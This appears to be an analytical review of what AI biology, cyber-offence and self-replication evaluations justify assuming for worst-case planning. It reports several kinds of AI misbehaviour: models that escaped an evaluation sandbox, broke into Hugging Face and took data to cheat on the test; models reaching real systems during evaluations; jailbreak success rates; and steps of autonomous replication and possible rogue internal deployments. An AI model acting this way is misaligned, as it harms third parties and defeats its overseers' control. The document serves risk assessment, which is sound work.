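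By this account, the evidence concerned Anthropic's safeguards more than the models' abilities. That could still be a good reason to act, since a dangerous model's safety depends on its safeguards. But the government did not publish which harmful tasks this jailbreak made possible, or how much more the models helped with those tasks than other available models did. Outsiders would need to know both to judge whether the jailbreak justified withdrawing the models.

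Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. HSE's precautionary method also allows action on incomplete evidence, but it requires a "good reason" and enough openness for outsiders to challenge it. Outsiders could not examine the reason in this case.

OpenAI soon accepted a restriction too, releasing GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only, because companies had seen what the government could do to Anthropic. The Center is an advocacy group that criticizes the administration, and Conner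 wrote both this analysis and the October article. But in June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had also described case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

Conner accepts that the controls on Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, and thinks the president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model. He wants Congress to require disclosure and allow courts to review each use of that power. Congress could also require officials to name the harm they fear, the ability or safeguard failure that makes it credible, and the test that revealed that ability or failure. Officials could keep the dangerous details classified, and a court could still check whether the evidence was relevant to the harm.

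## What do biological uplift results justify assuming?

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were adding safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. Meanwhile, researchers in Massachusetts were running the largest public trial of whether language models help novices do hands-on biology. Novices with access to the models did no better on the main measure than those with only the internet.

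### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which the research non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields.

All 153 participants first had four hours of training in how to use language models. The organisers then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

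Together, the five tasks imitated the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with low-risk materials. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three of the "core" tasks among them. The scientists judging the results did not know which group each participant was in. The success rates come from Hong and colleagues' paper and from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers.

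| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring out tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The top row represents 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the one for growing cells is close. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, that difference was significant (80% against 63%). The group with models also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked.

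### What the trial leaves open

"No significant difference" means that the models may have had no effect, but it doesn't rule out a large one. On the main measure, the group with models succeeded 0.79 times as often as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could have cut a novice's chances of success by about three-quarters or multiplied them by 2.6.

Before the results came out, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the other group would complete the core tasks. The results surprised many of them, but their forecasts imply that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the interval still includes that figure. The trial is more informative about absolute success rates. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so 27% was clearly too high for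 these novices and these models.

The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect when successes were so rare. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time.

They therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models multiply a novice's success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that models help at all. The most likely effect is 1.42, but a worst-case assumption should use the top of the range, 2.62, and even that describes only average novices using the models of mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be suitable for estimating worst-case risk.

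An essay by one of the trial's authors, published by METR (2026), reports that the trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. It also gave researchers a baseline for what novices can do, which had been a major point of disagreement. But the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers run on every model. The proposal would work only if developers could tighten a model's safeguards after release, so it would not help with an open-weight model.

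### Clumsy hands or bad advice?

The low success rates fit a familiar argument that biology depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down. On this view, a chatbot can explain a procedure but can't make a beginner good at it. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and the research institute RAND tested this explanation by examining the conversations and laboratory notebooks of the group with access to models (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*).

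Before starting the practical work in the DNA task, participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of those requests as correct. Only 12 people completed the task, so 44 appeared to have known what to do but failed at the practical work.

Many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were correct. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong materials in their last attempt, and 4 more used the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 used an approach that could have worked, including the 12 who succeeded.

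So 31 people went wrong at a step that needed no manual skill, and 17 went wrong later. The models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had seen a sign of this in their own data. Participants with models requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Forecasts based on the trial should take into account why novices failed. A new model can give them better advice, but it doesn't improve their manual skill. If bad advice caused much of the failure in 2025, the result will become outdated sooner than if manual skill were the whole problem.

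Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that success at the practical step "could be as high as 41%", which is 12 out of 29. This is a best-case figure because nobody knows how the other 31 would have done with a workable approach, and the people who found one may also have been more careful at the bench. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and 41% had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task, or 32% of the group instead of 16%. Good advice could at best have roughly doubled the success rate on this task, and a novice would still have had to complete the other two.

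Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made. The newer models also cope much better with badly written questions, which matters because novices often don't know what to ask. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift, but nobody has published one yet. A correct answer helps only if the novice recognises it and acts on it. In the 2025 trial, people who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model.

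### When a model outscores the experts

OpenAI's o3 was one of the models available in the trial. Earlier in 2025, according to the METR essay, it had outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities from the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet novices with access to o3 and several similar models mostly failed. The expert baseline on the test is only 21.6%, but those experts can work with viruses in a laboratory, so scoring well on the test is clearly different from being able to do the work.

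Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking, for any such result, what the evaluators measured and which claims that measurement supports. In some biology tests, for example, a model must find errors that the designers inserted into a published procedure. A good score is not direct evidence that the model can help someone work out why a real experiment failed. The research group Epoch AI adds that a real attacker could look up the correct published version.

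Low scores on these tests used to help developers rule out a danger, but leading models now outscore experts on most of them. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many of the tasks are no longer informative. The recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. This is a reason to worry more about new models than old ones, but it does not show how much more anyone would achieve with the new models.

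Developers' uplift trials are more relevant because they involve people. But Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 tested planning, and most public studies with human participants also test planning or finding information. The few hands-on studies before Active Site's were short or had ten or fewer participants, according to Hong and colleagues.

A planning trial can't show how often a plan would lead to a finished product. But the reanalysis makes planning results more relevant than they seemed when the Active Site trial came out. About half of the people who started the DNA task failed because of a bad plan, so a newer model that reliably corrects bad plans would remove a real obstacle.

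### Judging a model by its predecessors

No developer can run an eight-week trial before each release, so evaluators often compare a new model with earlier ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) is a recent example. SecureBio received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before OpenAI released the model.

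GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on tests of molecular biology and of highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed, not as a distinct step change in biological capabilities.

This supports keeping OpenAI's current assumption about GPT-6 Astra, if that assumption is right. Modest changes can also add up. An OpenAI model that SecureBio tested earlier scored 52% on the same test, already above the score of every expert who had taken it. The score has since risen nine points, and comparisons with experts can't show how much that gain matters.

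The comparison was more useful for checking safeguards. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate filters that block them. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters off, on requests for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. An early version refused only about 2% of these requests, whereas previous models had refused all of them at the same stage. SecureBio could tell from this difference that something had gone wrong and reported it, which let OpenAI fix it before release. The updated version refused every request, as the versions with full safeguards had throughout.

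### How much does inexperience protect?

Sceptics can accept all of these measurements and still doubt that a novice could make a weapon. Many of them argue that this takes tacit knowledge. The trial gives them some support, because participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That makes sense if some skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that “tacit knowledge” covers skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that people learn basic manual techniques within days under supervision and within weeks without it, but take years to learn to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, and note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees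 in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices with only the internet learned to grow human cells, which surprised Hong and colleagues, who had expected this task to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But only 12% of the same group produced the harmless virus. Laboratory inexperience is evidently a much stronger barrier for some tasks than for others, so an evaluator who relies on it has to say which skill an attack requires and how long that skill takes to learn.

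Another objection is that attackers have to obtain materials and a place to work. Active Site supplied both, so the trial did not measure how many novices would have failed to get them. This obstacle is real, but models may make it easier to overcome. On SecureBio's test of evading DNA suppliers' checks, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards scored about 70%, slightly less than GPT-6 Astra. That result concerns screening software, and nobody placed an order with a supplier.

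The remaining objection is that the trial's tasks are some distance from building a weapon. The virus in the trial cannot replicate on its own, and Active Site says it is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. Participants also did the tasks separately and never had to combine them into one project. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a review of hundreds of papers on how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk, and on the work still needed to connect the two. Turner, a data scientist with about 15 years in and around biodefence, began the review mostly as a primer for new members of a university lab.

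Differences between the trial and a real attack can also make the danger greater than the results suggest. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, could not study the tasks at home and could not ask anyone for help. A real attacker might have a year and help from someone knowledgeable. According to the METR essay, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what AI would do in the real world.

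The sceptics are right that a benchmark score alone can't establish that a novice could build a weapon. But their case is a weaker reason to leave novices out of a worst-case assumption, because the best evidence for that case comes from a trial in which the models often gave wrong answers, and newer models have corrected several of those mistakes.

### The novice

The evidence supports planning for a novice who has some scientific education, an equipped laboratory, several months to work and a current model without safeguards. Planners should assume that the model gives mostly sound advice, even when the questions are vague. They can reasonably assume that this novice is about two and a half times as likely to complete work like the trial's core tasks as someone with only the internet, but still more likely to fail than to succeed.

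The figure of two and a half comes from the top of the range for the 2025 models. Models have given better advice since then, which is a reason to treat the figure as provisional and to raise it if a trial of newer models finds more uplift. A low success rate is also not very reassuring if many people try. At the trial's 5% rate, about 50 of a thousand people given the same laboratory and eight weeks would finish.

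This assumption applies only to someone who has an open-weight model, a stolen model or a reliable way around the safeguards. Turner tried to have AI agents check the facts in the review, and nearly every model refused at some point because of the subject. An ordinary user would meet the same refusals.

The evidence does not support assuming that a typical novice could cause a pandemic. No participant had to obtain restricted materials, work with a dangerous virus or turn anything into a weapon. Anyone converting these results into expected deaths has to estimate the chance of success at each of these steps separately.

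### The trained team

The Active Site result offers almost no reassurance about trained teams, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked and can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. A model that is of little use to a beginner might save such a team months, or it might add little because the team already knows most of what the model could tell it. No public trial has tested which is closer to the truth. The METR essay explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, and that success is difficult to define for research that nobody has done before.

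There is good evidence that skilled people want this kind of help. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more dangerous in order to study them. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the cases are not evidence of "the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude". Anthropic thought the cases showed that state actors of concern run significant research efforts and routinely get around its access controls. This makes the team a realistic attacker, but the cases don't show how much the model would help.

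Evaluators are starting to test skills that a team would need. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on its specialist biology model, lists tests of predicting how proteins behave alongside the usual questions about laboratory work. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio built a test of whether coding agents can recreate specialist biological software from a published description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers withhold parts of such software to prevent misuse, and that an agent able to rebuild it could undermine that protection. In SecureBio's assessment, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards did well on this test and in some cases beat the published results.

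OpenAI has also commissioned a simulation of several weeks of laboratory work, in which the model designs the experiments, operates the instruments and recovers from mistakes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it does not yet have a threshold for what would be concerning, so the scores are not yet enough to decide what to plan for.

The evidence supports assuming that a current model without safeguards speeds up a trained team's work with known methods, catches errors in the team's plans, and can rebuild some of the specialist software that other developers have withheld. It does not support assuming that the model gives the team the idea for a new weapon or replaces a leading specialist.

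The most direct evidence on new biological threats comes from two experts in pandemic science, who tried to get ideas for them from GPT-6.2 Astra without its safeguards. They concluded that it "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative ways. But OpenAI had told them to use minimal, open-ended prompts, to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge. A trained team would ask much more pointed questions and keep asking for months, so this result doesn't rule out that such a team could get ideas for new threats from the model.

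## What do cyber-offence results justify assuming?

A worst-case assumption about hacking is easier to check than one about biology. Evaluators can build a safe copy of the target and let the model attack it. Real-world effects also appear quickly, because an attacker needs no laboratory or materials. Software makers announce the flaws they fix, and many victims report break-ins, so if an evaluator concludes that a model can find serious flaws, anyone can compare that conclusion with public evidence within about six months.

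### From single puzzles to whole networks

The narrowest tests are capture-the-flag exercises, which Goemans and colleagues used in their safety case template. Each tests a skill such as reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) in a small, self-contained system. In ExploitBench, a test in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a model receives a flaw and must write a complete exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw.

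Finding the flaw is a separate skill. FrontierCyber, a test by the security company Irregular, includes real software and devices in which a model may find zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't know about. Because these flaws are real, if a model finds them in the test, there is little doubt that it can find similar ones elsewhere.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model has to plan an attack and chain many steps together. AISI planted a vulnerable route for models to find in each of its first two ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, but not in its newest, Zero Energy.

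The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

| Test | Task | Leading result | What a real attack would add |
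|---|---|---|---|
| Expert capture-the-flag exercises | Exploit a weakness in one small system | Claude Mythos Preview, 73% | A network to cross |
| ExploitBench | Turn a given flaw into a working exploit | GPT-6 Astra, 100% | Finding the flaw |
| FrontierCyber | Attack real software and devices | GPT-6 Astra, several zero-days | An organisation defending itself |
| The Last Ones | 32-step attack on a small company, about 20 hours' work for an expert | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 6 of 10 runs | Security staff, and no planted route |
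| Cooling Tower | 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Newer version of Mythos Preview, 3 of 10 runs | Security staff, and no planted route |
| Zero Energy | Attack on a better-secured company | GPT-6.2 Astra, 12 of 12 runs | Security staff |

AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens for each expert exercise and 100 million for each attempt at its first two ranges. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so that benchmark is saturated, but the model scored only 42.4% on ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark.

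### Twelve out of twelve

Zero Energy imitates the office network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and experts reviewed the security of the design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the range took five months to build and that models solved it the first time AISI used it.

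GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. It says both Astra models did original security research, which it had not seen before in its ranges: they formed hypotheses about the network and built their own tools to test them.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below 78%, its chance of succeeding 12 times in a row would be about 5% or less (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). So under these conditions the model is reliable as well as capable. Its median successful run cost about $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which is well within the $1,000 available to the non-expert attacker in Goemans and colleagues' template.

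In several ways, the conditions were easier than those of a real attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but nobody watching for intruders, so the runs can't show whether a model would avoid detection. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer ways in. A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no passwords but started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold. AISI plans to test breaking in separately from moving around inside.

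### Did the tests run ahead of events?

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. If that was right, people with access to such models should have found many more flaws in real software, and attackers should have started using AI to break into poorly defended organisations.

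The first happened within months. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, July 2026) reported that new models had abruptly raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. In October, the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws, according to Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive. He credits AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

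Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates over the summer without a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, experts still saw no matching rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The two statements are compatible because attackers can use AI more often without exploiting new flaws as fast as defenders find them.

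By the NCSC's dates, the test came about five months before the misuse. But attackers didn't need anything like Mythos. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that attackers combined cheap open models, or model access from illegal resellers, with software that security professionals had written to test their clients' defences. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to compromise the European Commission. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent.

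AI mostly increased the volume of the autumn's attacks rather than the attackers' skill, and Goemans and colleagues' template doesn't cover that kind of uplift. A success rate on a hard cyber range is a poor measure of volume, so evaluators who want to anticipate this kind of harm should also report the cost of each success and repeat the test on the best open models. In another study, AISI found that open-weight models were closer to the frontier in hacking than in 2025, when they had lagged by 6 to 10 months. It warned that open-weight models might not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

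In one case, a real attack preceded the public test result. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal hacking evaluations had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to CSIS's summary of OpenAI's preliminary account, the models exploited an unknown flaw, gained higher privileges, moved between systems and took information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. AISI did not publish a result on a network without a planted route until December. A single incident can't establish a success rate, but it proves that the ability worked against a real company.

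According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most cases across the four companies involved basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

This comparison is the best check on anchoring so far in any field, and it supports taking high scores seriously. It can't show that the April result was an overestimate, even though few attacks followed at first. Anthropic had limited Mythos Preview to selected partners because of its capabilities, so criminals mostly didn't have it. If a test result prompts a precaution that works, the predicted harm won't occur even if the result was right. Victims also often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, so the NCSC's count of AI-assisted attacks may be too low.

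### From a simulated break-in to a power cut

A planner who knows that GPT-6.2 Astra can take over Zero Energy might want to assume that it could cut off a region's electricity. To do that, an attacker would have to get into the operator's network from outside and avoid detection by the people monitoring it. They would then have to cross from the office computers to the equipment that controls the physical process, and make that equipment do damage that staff couldn't quickly reverse by hand.

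Zero Energy tested movement through an office network. Cooling Tower tested an attack on industrial controls, which the newer version of Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts with no defenders present. No published range requires a model to do both against defenders who respond. Multiplying the separate success rates wouldn't reliably estimate the chance of completing the whole attack, because a security team that notices the first step can stop the rest.

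However, the attacker may not need the model for every step. CSIS compares an attacker's existing resources to a partly built ladder, with AI adding some of the missing rungs. A state's hackers might already have access to a power company and know its equipment, and use the model only to move faster, while a criminal with a chatbot would need it for nearly everything.

Planners can treat an AI-assisted attack on critical infrastructure as a credible scenario because the ability exists in simplified form and experts can describe the remaining steps. The NCSC goes further in *Cyber chief*, forecasting AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. A water company could reasonably assume that an automated intruder will reach its control equipment if nobody is watching the network. The tests do not support assuming a long regional blackout, since none of them measured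 how much damage an intruder could do or how fast operators would recover.

### When a model fails the hardest range

Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower in April, but by May a newer version of the same model had solved it, without a new product launch. Anyone who had ruled out attacks on industrial equipment because of the first result would have had to reverse that decision within weeks. AISI concludes that a later version of a model can change estimates as much as a new model does.

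More computing time can also turn a failure into a success. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on AISI's first two ranges and found that performance rose in proportion to the logarithm of the token budget, with no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%.

A planner can use that pattern to ask who could afford a success. Suppose a model completes 10 of 32 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million. If every tenfold increase adds another 6 steps, it would complete all 32 with about 46 billion tokens:

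100 million × 10^((32 − 16)/6) ≈ 46 billion

If the run with 100 million tokens cost $100, the longer one would cost about $46,000. The attack would then be too expensive for a teenager but not for a criminal gang or a state. This estimate could be too low, because the model might get permanently stuck on one step, or too high, because a better scaffold might let it complete the attack for much less. Still, a planner can use the estimate to rule out the attack for a particular kind of attacker instead of for everyone.

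Even that exclusion may not last long. According to the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI rated the model below its Critical level because it could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. AISI's later results were consistent with that rating. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although AISI notes that it might have done so with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The low scores seem to have been accurate for that model, but GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, solved Zero Energy in every completed run. Judged by the models on the market, a planner's decision in July to exclude the scenario would have stayed correct for about two months.

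### The RSA records

RSA encryption depends on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) describes how the public record for factoring such a number, which had stood at 829 bits since 2020, was broken twice in September 2026. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and used machines that would otherwise have been idle.

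The standard hacking tests had not measured this ability to make a huge calculation run faster. AISI's exercises cover skills such as web exploitation in small systems, and its ranges test attacks on networks. General tests of software engineering come closer to measuring it. AISI calculates from METR's results that the length of the software tasks that models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months, so planners could see the underlying skill improving. But someone would still have had to think of applying that skill to factoring.

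A suitable test would have been easy to write. Evaluators could ask an agent to speed up a factoring program, measure the gain on smaller numbers, and extrapolate. For the number field sieve, the usual method for numbers of this size, the work needed to factor N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

By this estimate, an 896-bit number takes about 7 times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as an 896-bit one. That fits Weis's statement that 1024-bit keys, which some older systems still use, are now vulnerable to many organisations with data centres full of graphics chips. A 2048-bit key, the common modern size, would take roughly a billion times as much work as a 1024-bit one. Planners should therefore assume that well-equipped attackers can break 1024-bit keys, but faster software of this kind doesn't justify assuming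 that they can break 2048-bit keys.

### Giving defenders a head start

An exploit doesn't work on systems where the flaw has been fixed, so the worst case depends on who finds the flaw first and how quickly users install the fix, as well as on what the model can do. Suppose defenders take 30 days after getting a model to find and fix a flaw, and users take another 60 days to install the fix. Attackers who get a comparable model one month after defenders would have up to 60 days to exploit the flaw, but they would have no time if they got it five months after defenders.

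Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected partners Mythos Preview for defensive work, was meant to create such a gap. The gap looked short at first, because in less than a month GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview, too few runs to tell the two models apart. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that the defenders' lead was disappearing faster than expected. But for an attacker who can't get past a company's safeguards, the gap lasts until a comparable open-weight model appears, which will probably be later.

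OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra followed the same logic. At launch, the company blocked exploit creation but allowed defensive tasks such as reviewing code for flaws. It planned to give the advanced functions first to testers, then to defenders through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI reserves a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer requests for approved security users, whom it continues to monitor.

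Restricted release of this kind is an if-then commitment in which the test result determines who gets the model. There is little reason to restrict a model that can't find serious flaws, because early access wouldn't give defenders a useful lead. Wide release of a model that can find them would help attackers before anyone had time to fix the flaws. The restriction also has to withstand jailbreaks. On OpenAI's set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attackers can search for the jailbreaks that work and share them, so their success rate could be higher than the remaining 8.5%.

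Defenders have disadvantages that early access doesn't remove. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A hospital can't risk letting its own AI agent crash a server that holds patient records, while an attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy by telling organisations to connect fewer systems to the internet and install fixes within hours.

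Many organisations can't patch all their systems quickly. A company that updates its laptops overnight may run factory or pumping equipment for years without a fix, because stopping it is expensive or the manufacturer no longer supports it. AI-assisted defence does little for such equipment, and each published flaw gives attackers another way in. Planners should make their most severe cyber assumptions about these systems, even if the latest models make well-maintained software safer.

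## What do results on autonomous replication and AI research justify assuming?

Developers also test for dangers other than an attacker using a chatbot. An AI agent might copy itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. AI might also speed up AI research so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

### Can a model copy itself?

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up copies of itself and keeps them running without human help. The agent has to obtain money, computing power and its own weights (the file of numbers that makes up the model), and start a copy on another machine. It then has to persist, which means keeping the copy running when bills fall due, software breaks or someone tries to shut it down.

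AISI tested these parts separately in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 families. With ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time on 15 families, and on nine families when only the hardest versions were counted. The models could rent computers and copy weights out of weakly secured systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. AISI concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating by themselves. In December 2025, it reported that two newer models had succeeded in more than 60% of its replication tests, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to work. Both results predate every model released in 2026, so they give only a lower bound on what those models can do.

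Passing a test of each step in replication does not show that a model can complete the whole process. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt at a step will succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). If replication takes four such steps and the model gets one try at each, its chance of completing all four is about 1 in 40,000. With ten tries at each, the chance is about 7%. The true figure depends on the consequences of failure, since a rejected payment does little harm but a theft that a security team notices may end the attempt. Evaluators also set up each step properly in a test, whereas a model replicating outside one has to start from whatever state it left behind in the previous step.

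Failing one step of autonomous replication does not firmly limit a model, because a person can do that step for it. For example, someone with a passport can pass the identity check that stopped the model, so failing the check limits only an agent with no human accomplice. Similarly, nobody needs to steal a model's weights if anyone can download them.

In December 2024 a team at Fudan University announced that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had created live copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials respectively. The researchers had told the models to do so and given each one its own files and a machine able to run it. The trials showed that these models could do the copying step, but not that they could pay for a computer, take weights from a guarded one or survive an attempt to remove them. The results therefore do not establish that models can already do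 all of this, as some researchers have claimed.

METR used a more general measure when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated that the model succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a range from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours. This fit the earlier trend, and METR judged the model a low risk for "rogue replication". An agent that becomes unreliable after a few hours of work would probably struggle to keep itself running for months. But that argument depends on measuring a limit, and METR could not find one for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026.

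An agent inside an AI company might not need money or stolen weights. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) found it plausible that agents there could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate by themselves without anyone knowing, and that they had a motive to do so.

Planners can reasonably treat replication with a human accomplice, or on a developer's own computers, as credible. They have much less reason to assume that an agent could spread by itself and survive for months while people tried to remove it, because neither RepliBench nor the Fudan trials tested a copy against determined defenders.

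### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic intends its automated-research threshold to cover any field where fast progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics and weapons. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess. Faster AI research could also make every other threat in the policy develop very quickly.

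There are two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The earlier rate means both what it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
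- It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

Gains in AI compound, so doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. At double that rate, it would make two years' progress in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

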